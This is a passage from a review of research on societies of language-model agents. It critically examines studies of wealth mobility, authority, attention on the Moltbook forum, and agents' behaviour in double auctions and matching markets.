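The difference in persistence between the two-week and 12-week runs is unlikely to be luck. All four 12-week runs had lower persistence than all nine two-week runs, which would happen about once in 715 times if length made no difference. A drop is expected, since any movement tends to weaken the link to the starting order over time, so the size of the drop is more informative than its direction.

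What happens after week 12 is much less clear. The correlation was 0.83 at 12 weeks and 0.75 at 26. If it had kept shrinking at the pace of the first two weeks, it would have been about 0.80 and 0.62. The share of agents in a new fifth also hardly rose after week 12. Perhaps the town settles into a lasting order in which some agents in the middle still change places. But only one run went that far, and it may have been unusually rigid.

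### The opening balances

Regmi and colleagues almost certainly created most of the inequality themselves when they set the agents' opening balances. They do not explain how they chose those balances, but the Gini was close to 0.67 from early on. Over the 26-week run, the agents' dealings narrowed the gap a little. The Gini rose slightly for two weeks, fell to about 0.64 by week 10 and then levelled off.

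The agents could hardly have created this wealth ranking in two weeks, because too little money changes hands. Over that period, wages came to roughly 2,600 rupees per agent, and residents' own purchases (business revenue minus tourist spending) came to about 2,000. The median agent held about 24,000 rupees. Two weeks of earning and spending therefore amount to about a tenth of what a typical agent already has, so the ranking will stay much the same whatever the agents decide. A run with equal opening balances would show how much inequality the agents create themselves, but none of the 91 runs tested this.

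The share of wealth at stake also matters in simulations without language models. *The biased interaction game* (2026) describes 50 rule-following agents that set aside 95% of their wealth to fund their interactions with one another, a share chosen to produce mobility. Over 50,000 rounds, agents moved between bands of the hierarchy 23.2 times on average, while the hierarchy stayed intact, much as in random exchange.

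Wealth fifths also leave out part of what people usually mean by class. Regmi and colleagues measure an agent's wealth as its wallet plus its bank balance, and count money in business accounts separately. The owner of a thriving café doesn't move up the ranking until some of the takings reach the owner's personal account. The fifths also don't show whether a worker became an owner. Workers may have no way to do so, because none of the actions Regmi and colleagues name lets an agent buy or open a business.

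### Where the tourists' money went

Regmi and colleagues tested whether a boom would change the ranking by raising pay. They compared runs in which a tourist arrived every two hours on average with runs in which six arrived every hour, a twelvefold difference. Revenue over two weeks was 4.62 times as much in the busier runs, at about 1,337,000 rupees compared with 289,000.

This increase is the product of two changes, apart from rounding. The number of businesses making any sale rose from 304 to 458 of the 762, a factor of 1.50, and revenue per active business rose from 953 to 2,922 rupees, a factor of 3.07.

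Wages rose only from about 260,000 rupees to 267,000, a difference well within chance. Less than 1% of the additional revenue went to staff, and wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed the prices of only about a dozen of the 3,981 menu items in a run, however many tourists came. Residents' own purchases stayed at about 200,000 rupees in total, and neither the Gini coefficient nor median wealth changed detectably.

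Regmi and colleagues conclude that the gains from the boom stayed in the firm and did not reach wages. The accounts support this but don't show why owners left wages alone. Agents used the price-setting action about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. Part of the rigidity comes from the design, since menus start with preset prices that change only when an owner acts. Regmi and colleagues say they have not separated this effect from the agents' choices. They propose reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but have not tried it. If one sentence in the prompt restored the link between revenue and pay, the finding would reflect what the prompt brings to the model's attention much more than how such agents run an economy.

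### A grant of 5,000 rupees

The cash grant to 20 randomly chosen agents tested whether money would circulate once it reached households directly. After 311 simulated hours, or about 13 days, the recipients still held 96.7% of it. They had spent an average of 2,096 rupees since the grant, compared with 1,896 for the other 80 agents. The 200-rupee difference is 4% of the grant and could be due to chance.

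Some of the gap between the agents and human households, which spend 20 to 50%, may come from the short window, since household studies usually count spending over months. The town may also offer little to spend money on. Food is the only purchase among the actions that Regmi and colleagues name, and people who receive extra money don't eat much more. Rent, school fees, a motorbike or a sick relative would give the agents more reasons to spend.

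Whatever the cause, hoarding helps keep the ranking in place. An agent that doesn't spend the money it receives keeps the rank that comes with it, and the money doesn't become anyone else's income. In human economies, much of a windfall reaches other households when the recipient spends it.

### Changing the model and removing memory

Regmi and colleagues also reran the two-week town with a different backing model, gpt-oss-20b, using the same nine random starting points. Every outcome they measured shifted. The Gini rose by 5.8%, median wealth fell by 22.9%, and the share of agents changing fifth rose by 62.4%, from 21% to about 34%. Each shift had a p-value of 0.0039, which is the chance that all nine matched pairs would move in the same direction by luck and the lowest value that nine pairs can produce.

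By this measure, two weeks with gpt-oss-20b produced about half as much additional mobility as ten more weeks with Qwen, the original model. The experiment doesn't separate gpt-oss-20b's choices from its errors, so this result doesn't show that the model creates a more open society. Its economic actions failed more than twice as often as Qwen's, and 27% of its calls hit the limit on output length, compared with 15% for Qwen. A purchase or shift that fails for technical reasons changes an agent's balance much as bad luck would, and bad luck moves agents up and down the ranking.

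Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any economic outcome. The Gini changed by 0.4%, rank persistence by 0.1% and median wealth by 4.1%. But the comparison had only six matched pairs, so an effect could be significant only if all six moved the same way. Six pairs can also be noisy. In a placebo test, Regmi and colleagues changed only which agents belonged to which places, and two of the eight measures still reached that threshold. Memory also had little time to matter, because after two weeks an agent has few old debts or broken promises to remember.

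These results all come from one map. Regmi and colleagues had planned 30 random starting points per condition but ran nine, because they moved to their own servers and chose to do fewer, longer runs. They have released the data from all 91 runs, so others can check, for example, whether the agents who kept their rank were business owners.

### Ten or twenty simulated years

Some simulations cover much more than half a year. The longest with a detailed social life is *Agentopia* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026), in which 100 agents make friends, pursue goals and look after their needs for ten simulated years. Each agent receives a "life reward", a score meant to mirror human well-being. Wang and colleagues then use the simulated lives to train the underlying model by rejection sampling, generating many examples and training on those that score well.

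In Agentopia, 24.2% more peers respected an agent after training, and 15.9% more liked it. These gains are the closest that the reported results come to social mobility, but they compare a trained model with an untrained one and don't show an agent rising past its neighbours. Regmi and colleagues note that Agentopia doesn't measure the economy as a whole because its time steps are coarse and its goals concern well-being. It therefore provides no measure of rank persistence to compare with the 0.752 from Pokhara.

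Ten simulated years also contain less activity than one might expect. A full run of *Agentopia* uses 13.7 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, across 567,000 calls to the language model. That is at most 11 calls per agent per simulated week, compared with about 140 actions per simulated week for a Pokhara agent.

EconAgent is a 2024 simulation in which agents decide how much to work and consume. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for rebuilding such models, reran it with 100 agents for 20 simulated years. Agents made one round of decisions per month, which gives 240 rounds, fewer than the 336 hours in two weeks in Pokhara. *Shachi* reports output, unemployment, inflation and the Gini coefficient, but not rank persistence, which would show whether agents keep their place in the wealth ranking. Measuring it would take only a few lines of code if the program stored each agent's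 wealth at the start and the end.

It is also unclear whether agents keep developing in long runs. Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, ran a small version of Agentopia with five agents and a much smaller model. Two of the three runs completed a simulated year, and the third stopped after 50 weeks because the accumulated text no longer fitted into the prompt. Between 14% and 18% of the agents' descriptions of what they did alone were exact copies of their own earlier ones. In a ten-week test, 58% were copies when agents had one solo activity per day, as in the original Agentopia, and 10% were copies when they had four. Luo ran each version of this test only once.

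*AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026), a paper from the company Latrix, describes a related problem, "self-locking". New events keep appearing in a simulated character's life, but the character stays in the same places and relationships, puts off decisions and never reaches the next stage of life. Li argues that this happens because the software repeatedly gives the model a description of who the character already is, and the model continues it. In a 40-day test of eight models, 79% to 88% of the events repeated a broad theme. Most people's weeks would also score high on this measure, so the figure needs a human baseline. Li also reports a remedy that cut repetition from 61.8% to 39.4% in a separate comparison, but keeps the method secret.

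Self-locking is a rival explanation for low mobility. An agent may remain a waiter because its prompt contains the word "waiter" every morning, even if it could do other work in the economy. The Pokhara results give little support to the idea that memory causes this, since removing memory did not detectably increase movement between fifths. But the agents still received a description of their current situation, and nobody has tested what would happen over a simulated year.

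### Inheritance, schooling and births

Class in human societies also depends on what parents pass on to their children. A few agent societies include births, but each generation usually passes on something other than wealth.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which the prompt rises or falls. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 per answer. One version of the market fines an agent 500 for a wrong answer, and another charges 1 unit for every token the agent writes. A new agent replaces each bankrupt one, starting with 1,000 units and a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learn the payment rule.

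Dynasties formed even without inherited money. In the market that charged for tokens, the descendants of a single founder made up 93% of the final population on average, and all of it in eight of ten runs. In the market that fined errors, the leading family reached 47%. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, replacing two random agents each round with copies of other random agents. The leading family still reached 32% in that version, so chance alone produces sizeable dynasties in a population of 20.

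The token market replaced about as many agents per round as the random version did (1.99 against 2), so faster turnover can't explain the gap between 93% and 32%. The gap comes from the rule that only the most profitable agents are copied. Pilgrim and colleagues wrote this rule themselves, but it resembles what a company does when it copies the instructions of its best-performing agent. Under such a rule, agents whose only advantage is their instructions can take over a population even if every newcomer starts with the same amount of money.

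Other simulations pass on traits or texts. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026), offspring get a mutated average of their parents' strength, speed, intelligence and three other attributes, but the only run with reproduction had three births. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents have limited lifespans and can reproduce, and the texts they write stay in the world after they die, so later agents can use them, not just the writer's descendants. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) follows family lines among simulated hunter-gatherers to see which assigned moral types leave the most descendants. One type is prompted to have as many children as possible and not to help them.

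*EconGym* (2025), a testbed for economic policy, models young and old households and takes their initial ages and education levels from real data. A coded rule passes capital directly from one generation to the next, so a family's lasting wealth in such a model would partly reflect that rule.

Evidence on schooling is just as limited. Fan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.648 between education and wealth in AIvilization, but they had only one snapshot.

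None of these studies was designed to compare parents' wealth ranks with their children's, so there is no evidence yet that the children of poor LLM agents stay poor, that schooling helps them rise, or that agent societies are more or less mobile than human ones over a lifetime. Adding children to the Pokhara town would not be enough to test these claims. If each child inherited a parent's whole balance, and two weeks of wages still came to about a tenth of the median holding, the inheritance rule would at first make the children's ranks match their parents' almost perfectly. A more informative test would compare towns that differ only in that rule and run long enough for the children's own earnings to outweigh what they inherited.

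## Do hierarchies of authority and attention form, and do they last?

An agent can rank above others without being richer. It has authority if others do the work it proposes, and attention if they reply to it or vote for what it writes. Studies of agent societies regularly find that a few agents have far more authority or attention than the rest, but few of these studies check whether the same agents still have it later.

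As with wealth, a measurement on a single day cannot show whether the same agents stay at the top or every agent takes a turn there. A study has to compare the same agents' positions over time, as Regmi and colleagues did in the Pokhara town.

### Two clans and six outsiders

The most detailed experiment on authority is CAREB-MAS (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*). It was built to test an idea of the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong, who described rural society as a set of circles around each person, with obligations that weaken from close kin to acquaintances to strangers. Ji and colleagues argue that this pattern, which scholars often treat as specific to China, can arise from general social mechanisms, without any rule about Chinese culture.

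Ji and colleagues simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Six agents belong to one clan, six to another, and six have no relatives. The agents produce three goods, which each agent needs in its own proportions, so more of one good is useless without more of the others. In the symmetric condition, all agents start equally skilled at making each good. In the complementary condition, each group is better at making a different good. Ji and colleagues ran each condition five times with DeepSeek-V3 and repeated parts of the study with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all of which are now old models.

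Each round has four steps:

1. The program sorts the agents into communities, using a score from 1 to 5 for how closely each agent identifies with each other agent.
2. Within a community, agents make speeches and propose how to divide the work. Each states a plan for its own labour and may suggest plans for up to three others.
3. Each agent decides how to spend its own labour. Nobody can compel anyone, unlike in Artificial Leviathan, a 2024 simulation that ended with a single ruler.
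4. The community pools what it has made and shares it out according to the members' preferences. A series of prompts then has each agent rate the others' actions, judge them morally and update its identification scores.

An agent's authority score measures how closely other agents' final labour matches the plans it proposed for them. If one agent suggests that another spend 60% of its time on the first good and 20% on each of the other two, and the second agent does exactly that, the gap between the proposal and the final labour is zero. The program squares the gaps, adds them up over all the agent's proposals to others and takes the inverse, with a small adjustment for the number of proposals. An agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero.

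Correctly predicting what other agents will do raises an agent's authority score as much as influencing them does. An agent that tells a skilled potter to make pots will look authoritative even if the potter never reads the message. Each agent also states a plan for itself, so one could check whether agents moved away from their own plans and towards someone else's, but the authority score doesn't include that comparison.

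### What predicts authority

Ji and colleagues used regression to test what predicted an agent's authority. The number of proposals an agent made to others was by far the best predictor, with coefficients of 0.820 in the symmetric condition and 0.780 in the complementary one. An agent one standard deviation above average in proposals therefore tended to be about 0.8 standard deviations above average in authority. Adding proposals to the regression raised the share of variation in authority it explained from about 10% to about 70%. The complexity of an agent's speeches, its accumulated payoff and its identification with others made no reliable difference once proposals were included.

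Ji and colleagues conclude that authority belongs to the agents that set the agenda. Their definition of authority guarantees part of this result, since an agent that makes no proposals to others cannot have authority. Among agents that do make proposals, the formula favors those that make fewer. If every proposal misses by the same amount, an agent that makes three proposals scores lower than an agent that makes one, because the formula adds up the misses. The strong positive association between agenda-setting and authority therefore probably comes mostly from the difference between agents that make proposals and agents that make none. Rerunning the regression on proposers alone would show how much of the association remains.

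These regressions also use fewer observations than the 2,700 that five runs would give. Each has 540, which is one run's worth (18 agents times 30 rounds). The coefficients may come from a single run or from averages over all five. If they come from a single run, chance could explain much of the result.

### How much of the clan order emerged

In an appendix, Ji and colleagues list what they built into the village and what they think emerged from it. The inputs include family membership, starting identification scores, skills, preferences and a "kinship protection floor". The outcomes include cooperation that weakens with social distance, unequal authority, and a centre and periphery based on clans.

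The agents favoured their relatives. In the symmetric condition, 34.2% of proposals stayed within a clan and 6.9% went from one clan to the other. If agents had chosen recipients at random, the shares would have been about 20% and 24%. But agents can make proposals only within their own community, and identification scores largely determine who belongs to it. The program links two agents at the lowest score 15% of the time on average, compared with 55% at the highest. Relatives start with higher scores, and each agent's prompts repeatedly state its family. Some of the favouritism is therefore built in before the agents interact. None of the conditions removes the clans or shuffles their members, so it is impossible to tell how much the agents themselves added to it.

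The claim that clans shape authority rests on an interaction effect. In the symmetric condition, identifying closely with others was more positively associated with authority for clan members than for unaligned agents (interaction coefficient 0.603, p = 0.007). When the regression controlled for proposals, the coefficient fell to 0.114 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. That drop alone would not refute the claim, because clan members who identify closely with others may gain authority by proposing more.

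More seriously, the effect mostly disappears in the comparison of the three models. The coefficient is 0.070 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.089 for Gemini, neither significant, and 0.106 for GPT-4o-mini, significant only at the loose 10% level. Yet for the same DeepSeek model and condition, the original coefficient was 0.603, and another table lists it as 0.099 and significant. Different regression specifications may explain the discrepancy, but a result that depends this much on the specification is weak support for a theory of clans.

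The reported results may also cover only two models instead of three. In the main comparison of the full program with a stripped-down one, every number for DeepSeek-V3 matches the one for GPT-4o-mini to the third decimal. Two different models would hardly produce identical results, so one column is probably a copying error.

### Removing the social modules

Ji and colleagues ran a stripped-down program, without the emotional ratings, moral judgements and identification scores, to try to show that authority depends on these features. Its agents still knew their families and the history of the village. Average authority fell from 0.186 to 0.056 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.382 to 0.234 with Gemini. With DeepSeek-V3, the share of proposals addressed to others also fell, from 44% to 14%. Specialization in work hardly changed, which Ji and colleagues take to mean that the language models specialize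 without these features.

They conclude that the ranking of agents by authority also vanishes. A fall in the average authority score does not show this, since everyone's score can drop while the gaps between agents stay the same or even widen in relative terms. The average was bound to fall once agents stopped making proposals to each other. The right comparison would be between the Gini coefficients for authority in the two versions. The interaction between clan and identification also disappears in the stripped-down version, but only because that version has no identification score to put into the regression.

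Removing one module at a time gave less consistent results. Without the moral judgement module, DeepSeek agents' average authority rose from 0.186 to 0.252, so that module seems to restrain or redirect influence. The modules change how agents deal with each other, but this experiment does not establish that they create a hierarchy.

### Do the same villagers stay in charge?

Ji and colleagues call the authority in their village durable because it remains unequally distributed from round to round. Authority would also meet that test if the agents took turns holding it, since one agent would always have more than the rest.

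The paper's appendix contains a better test, a regression that estimates whether an agent's past authority predicts its later authority, with several other factors held constant. The coefficients are 0.033 in the symmetric condition and −0.136 in the complementary one. When the regression includes proposals, they are 0.099 and −0.105. None of the four is statistically significant. Some agents had more authority than others throughout, but having authority did not detectably help an agent keep it, so this evidence suggests that the village had no lasting elite.

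Leaders also received no higher payoffs than followers who had always been in the same community. Each member of a community receives a share of each good in proportion to its preference for that good. Its payoff is the amount it receives of the scarcest good, divided by its preference for that good. If two members with preferences of 0.2 and 0.3 share ten units of the scarcest good, they get four and six, and both have a payoff of 20. Agents that have always been in the same community therefore have identical payoffs. The payoff gaps in this village can only come from differences between communities, counting an agent alone as a community of one.

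Those gaps don't follow clan lines very well. In the symmetric condition, one clan averaged a total payoff of 51.0, the other 42.4, and the unaligned agents, who had no family, 42.9. The designers gave the two clans the same skills, so the first clan's lead must have come from chance or from the preferences its members happened to draw. If families formed a core with outsiders at its edge, both clans should have done better than the unaligned agents, but the second clan did slightly worse.

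### "Elites" in problem-solving teams

Concentration can appear without families or any other difference between the agents. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, gave teams of 8 to 512 agents tasks in coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. The agents in each team shared the same model and basic prompt. They could split a task, revise or contradict a statement, or merge several statements. The study covers about 98,000 runs and seven communication networks, from a chain, in which agents talk only to their neighbours, to a fully connected team.

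Larger teams divided the effort less equally:

| Agents in the team | Gini coefficient of effort | Share of the most active tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 21% |
| 128 | 0.31 | 23% |
| 512 | 0.39 | 29% |

Venkatesh and Cui compare these shares with perfect equality, under which a tenth of the agents would do a tenth of the work. A fairer baseline is random assignment, under which some agents would still contribute more than others, and the gaps would be relatively larger when each agent had less to do. The expected Gini coefficient is 0.20 for eight agents making about six contributions each, and 0.39 for 512 agents making two each. In the larger teams, each agent did have less to do, as the number of agents per subtask rose from about two to about nine. Random assignment might therefore produce much of the increase in inequality.

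There is some evidence that chance alone does not explain the concentration of effort. Agents were more likely to continue lines of reasoning that others had already worked on, and effort was more concentrated where this tendency was stronger. In the usual version of this rich-get-richer process, which has an exponent of 1, a statement with ten times as much activity is ten times as likely to attract the next step. Here the estimated exponent was only 0.16, so such a statement was about 1.4 times as likely to attract it.

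The concentration of effort also varied with the network. The most active tenth of agents accounted for 32% of the effort in a star, where one agent sits between all the others, and 17% in a chain. The designer chooses which agent is at the centre of a star, so some of that elite was appointed. But the share was also 32% in fully connected teams, where all positions are equivalent, so the network can't be the whole explanation. The share was also higher with GPT-4o-mini (25% across the main conditions) than with the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B (14%).

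"Elite" is still a strong word for these agents, because a run lasts only 20 steps and no memory carries over to the next. No agent can keep its position between runs, so the study can't show whether one would last. It does show that uneven coordination hurts performance. When Venkatesh and Cui added a rule that forced teams to merge competing statements once disagreements piled up, effort became less concentrated and task success rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and the network.

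### Moltbook

Moltbook is a public forum modeled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and humans are only supposed to watch. It opened in late January 2026, and several research groups began downloading its contents within days. No experimenter assigned its members to clans or networks, so researchers can use it to study ranks among agents outside the laboratory.

Three studies of the forum Moltbook found large inequalities, though in different things. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses a snapshot from 2 February, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) follows the forum until 8 February.

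| Study | Accounts | What it counted | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 6,159 | Posts and comments written | Gini 0.839 |
| Hou and Ji | 17,417 | Incoming interactions | Nearly half went to the top tenth |
| Price and colleagues | 15,083 | Posts written | Gini 0.601 |
| Price and colleagues | 15,083 | Upvotes received | Gini 0.992 |

Holtz notes that the Gini for activity exceeds the income Gini of practically every country, but this comparison means little because posting is voluntary and most people on most forums hardly post. Comparing the figures with one another is more useful. Upvotes were much more concentrated than posts, with replies in between, so the inequality in votes did not arise simply because some agents wrote more. The top tenth of agents received nearly half of the interactions, which is more than the top tenth's share of money under random exchange (33%) but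 less than its share of wealth in the Pokhara town (58%).

Accounts that started posting earlier received more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided accounts into four equal groups by the time of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per account, and the later groups averaged 33, 16 and 1.9. A few viral posts inflate the first average, but the median was also far higher in the first group (21) than in the last (1).

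Early accounts had more days to collect votes, and Price and colleagues did not correct for this. Early accounts also had less competition, and may have had more skilled owners or help from the platform during its quiet launch. Counting only the upvotes each account received in its first 24 hours would remove the advantage of extra days. Price and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with a rich-get-richer process.

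### The leaders change from day to day

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found no lasting leaders on the same forum in February. They drew a separate network of comments and replies for each day and ranked the accounts by PageRank, a measure in which attention counts for more if it comes from accounts that themselves receive a lot of it. The share of PageRank held by the top one, three, five or ten accounts dropped sharply after the first few days and stayed low. Only a handful of accounts stood out each day, and they changed from day to day.

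This is compatible with the earlier figures because the studies measured groups of different sizes. Hou and Ji's top tenth consists of about 1,740 accounts, while Li and colleagues looked at ten at most. As a forum grows from thousands of accounts to tens of thousands, any ten of them will tend to hold a smaller share, even if the top tenth holds as much as before.

Running totals, unlike daily counts, also include upvotes from earlier days, so an account with one huge success in January can lead the all-time table in February even if no one still replies to it. In the crawl by Price and colleagues, 46.3% of accounts posted or commented exactly once, and the median time between an account's first and last visible action was two and a half minutes. Total attention in such a population can be extremely unequal without any account staying at the top.

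The evidence for turnover also has weaknesses. Li and colleagues sorted each day's accounts by score, found the largest gap between neighbours and counted every account above it as a standout. Every list has a largest gap, so the method finds a standout even when attention is spread almost evenly, and a small change in scores can move the gap and replace half the group. They report that the standouts' identities vary, but they don't report a rank correlation from one day to the next. An account that slipped from second place to twentieth would drop out of the standout group even though it still outranked thousands of others.

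Attention on Moltbook also brought little influence. Li and colleagues compared the posts an agent wrote just before and just after commenting on another post. The later ones were no closer in meaning to that post than chance would predict. Agents also did not write more of what had earned them upvotes. When the researchers asked on the forum which users were influential, the agents did not agree on anyone and often gave invented references. These tests need accounts with many posts, and in the crawl by Price and colleagues only 1.5% of posting accounts had more than ten. Still, if even the busiest agents write the same things whatever others say or like, popular accounts have little influence over their audiences.

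### The people behind the accounts

Accounts on Moltbook don't reliably show who holds a high rank, because people create them. According to the security company Wiz, about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), who cite this figure in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only about 12% of the registered accounts had ever posted or commented.

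A person who posts from a different account each day would look like a series of short-lived leaders, so turnover among accounts is compatible with a lasting elite of operators. A person with 88 accounts can also use them to vote for one another. The most popular post in the data of Price and colleagues had 886,840 upvotes, about a fifth of all the upvotes that the identified accounts received. The post had nearly five times as many upvotes as there were accounts that posted or commented in the forum's first eight months, so most of its votes must have come from accounts that never wrote anything or that voted more than once. The upvote Gini of 0.992 may therefore reflect how easy it was to manufacture votes more than what the agents liked.

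Copied messages similarly distort the activity Gini. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of others, and the seven most common texts alone appeared more than 9,600 times. A script that pastes the same sentence a thousand times raises the Gini as much as a thousand original comments would. Recalculating without the duplicates would show how much of the 0.839 they account for.

Operators have a financial reason to do this. One text, which Holtz found in 2,050 copies, advertised a memecoin, a joke cryptocurrency whose price depends on attention. Another offered a way to "make a few buck". Price and colleagues found large numbers of formulaic posts for creating new tokens, and a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the same cryptocurrency. A high rank on an agent forum helps the owner of such an account advertise to whoever has money to spend.

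The platform also directs attention. Its feed can rank posts by score, so a post with a few early votes is shown to more agents and collects more votes. Every new agent joins the same five default communities, and one, "general", held two-thirds of all posts in the first days. In the song experiment described earlier, showing agents what others had chosen was enough to make popularity much more unequal. Moltbook's feed could have a similar effect without any agent looking up to another, which would fit the finding that agents barely respond to each other. Nobody has yet compared Moltbook's feed with one in random order.

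These explanations make it hard to treat the early data as evidence of a natural hierarchy among machines. Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a hybrid of humans and AI. The early crawls may also be far from complete. Price and colleagues counted 15,083 active accounts in 12 days, while De Marzo and colleagues, using later and fuller data, counted close to 124,000 in the busiest week of the launch period.

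### Moltbook after eight months

De Marzo and colleagues followed the forum until 6 October 2026 and collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents. By then, the number of agents active each week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak. Agents still wrote roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of new agents joined in daily.

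Attention remained very uneven, much as on human forums, with a few posts attracting an enormous amount of discussion and most attracting little. Most posts also stopped getting replies within hours, and this hardly changed between February and August. One popular post therefore can't keep bringing an agent new replies for long, and the agent would have to keep writing popular posts to stay on top.

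It is still unknown whether any agent keeps its rank over time, because De Marzo and colleagues studied how attention was distributed, not which agents received it. Moltbook is a better place to look now that it is smaller than at launch, since it has fewer newcomers and its accounts may stay long enough for their ranks to be tracked. With data like theirs, a simple test would be to rank accounts by replies received in March and again in September, count those that had left, and check whether the rest had kept their order. If Moltbook released information about who operates each account, grouping accounts by operator would show whether the operators had also kept their order.

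## Do markets of language-model agents behave like human markets?

A formula sets every price in AIvilization, and shop owners in the Pokhara town rarely changed their menus. Neither market can show whether language-model agents would find a sensible price by trading with one another. Economists have a standard test for this, the double auction, and they know how people perform in it.

### The double auction

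In a double auction, buyers announce what they would pay, sellers announce what they would accept, and anyone can take the best offer on the other side at any time. Most of the world's stock exchanges work this way.

Suppose four buyers want one unit each and value it at 10, 8, 6 and 4 dollars, while four sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of 2, 4, 6 and 8 dollars. At a price of 6 dollars, three buyers and three sellers are willing to trade, including the buyer and the seller who would just break even. At 7 dollars, three sellers but only two buyers are willing, and at 5 dollars, three buyers but only two sellers are. The competitive equilibrium price, at which supply matches demand, is therefore 6 dollars.

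A trade creates a surplus equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines how the two share it. The three trades at equilibrium create the maximum surplus in this market, 12 dollars. Efficiency is the share of that maximum that the traders realize, and it can be low even when everyone trades. If the buyers pay 9, 7, 5 and 3 dollars to the sellers with costs of 8, 6, 4 and 2, each of the eight traders gains a dollar, but the total surplus is only 8 dollars and efficiency is 67%.

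Traders in such a market don't know each other's values or costs, so they can't calculate the equilibrium. The economist Vernon Smith found in 1962 that human traders still get close to it within a few rounds.

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, replaced Smith's human subjects with LLM agents. Their market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Buyers' values and sellers' costs ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, so the equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. All the agents in a market ran on the same model, one of three from early 2026. Each market lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran ten markets per model. Up to 300 times per round, the program picked a random agent that had not yet traded and let it post an offer.

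The table shows results for the first and last rounds. Dispersion is the typical distance of transaction prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, then 4.1 | $1.94, then $2.24 | 24.7%, then 28.1% | 83%, then 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, then 3.5 | $2.00, then $1.82 | 20.1%, then 15.6% | 47%, then 67% |
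| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, then 6.2 | $2.33, then $2.13 | 27.6%, then 11.7% | 79%, then 91% |
| Smith's human subjects | 5, then 6 | $1.80, then $2.03 | 11.8%, then 3.5% | not reported |

Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, moved towards the equilibrium much as people do, but its dispersion in the last round was still about the same as that of Smith's subjects in their first round. Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to test the effect of model size.

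The paper also concludes that the agents' markets were less efficient than human ones, but it gives no efficiency figure for Smith's subjects. The number of trades can't be used instead, because the sixth trade in this market adds no surplus, so five trades can be fully efficient. The human figures also seem to describe a single session. The evidence that the agents' prices were more scattered is much stronger than the evidence that their markets were less efficient.

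### Waiting for one more cent

The shortfall came mostly from agents that would not close a deal. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited. Gemini agents accepted an offer when the gap between the best bid and the best asking price was about 50 cents on average, but GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap was almost zero.

With a limit of 300 offers, such small concessions left room for few trades. If every offer closes the gap by a cent, 300 offers are enough for three trades that each start a dollar apart, and GPT-5.4 agents averaged three trades per round. Struski and colleagues accept that a higher limit might produce more trades, but argue that slowness is itself a failing in a market. This is fair, though the standing instructions mentioned a limit without giving the number, so the agents had less reason to hurry than people who know a market is about to close.

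The opening offer also had a strong effect. When a GPT-5.4 agent on one side of the market made the first offer, agents on the other side almost always opened at exactly their own value or cost, a price that would earn them nothing. Among GPT-5.4 mini agents, buyers conceded more than sellers. Nearly 40% of buyers' increases were larger than 25 cents, while over 90% of sellers' reductions were a single cent. This difference probably helped keep prices above $2.00, since the two sides of the market were otherwise symmetrical.

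None of these habits suggests that the agents failed to understand the market. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Gode and Sunder showed that programs that make random offers, but never trade at a loss, can capture nearly all the surplus in a double auction. Those programs don't hold out for a better price. The comparison is loose because the two markets had different rules on time, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 did badly because it bargained too hard.

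### Matching students to schools

Some markets have no prices. Schools and hospitals often fill school places and training posts through a matching mechanism, a procedure that allocates them using everyone's ranked preferences. Economists judge these mechanisms on three properties. An allocation is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. It is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A mechanism is strategy-proof if applicants can never gain by misstating their preferences.

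*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested five matching mechanisms with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents applied for five places, knowing everyone's preferences and the rules. The researchers varied the preferences and described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries, which gave 30 settings per mechanism with 100 trials each. For comparison, they let agents negotiate freely in conversation for up to 30 rounds.

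The best-known mechanism is deferred acceptance. Each student applies to their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its favourite applicant and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and a school can replace the student it was keeping with one it prefers. Because acceptances are provisional, a student loses nothing by trying for a favourite school first. The Boston mechanism makes each acceptance final immediately. A student rejected by their first choice may find their second already full, so listing a safer school first can be a better strategy.

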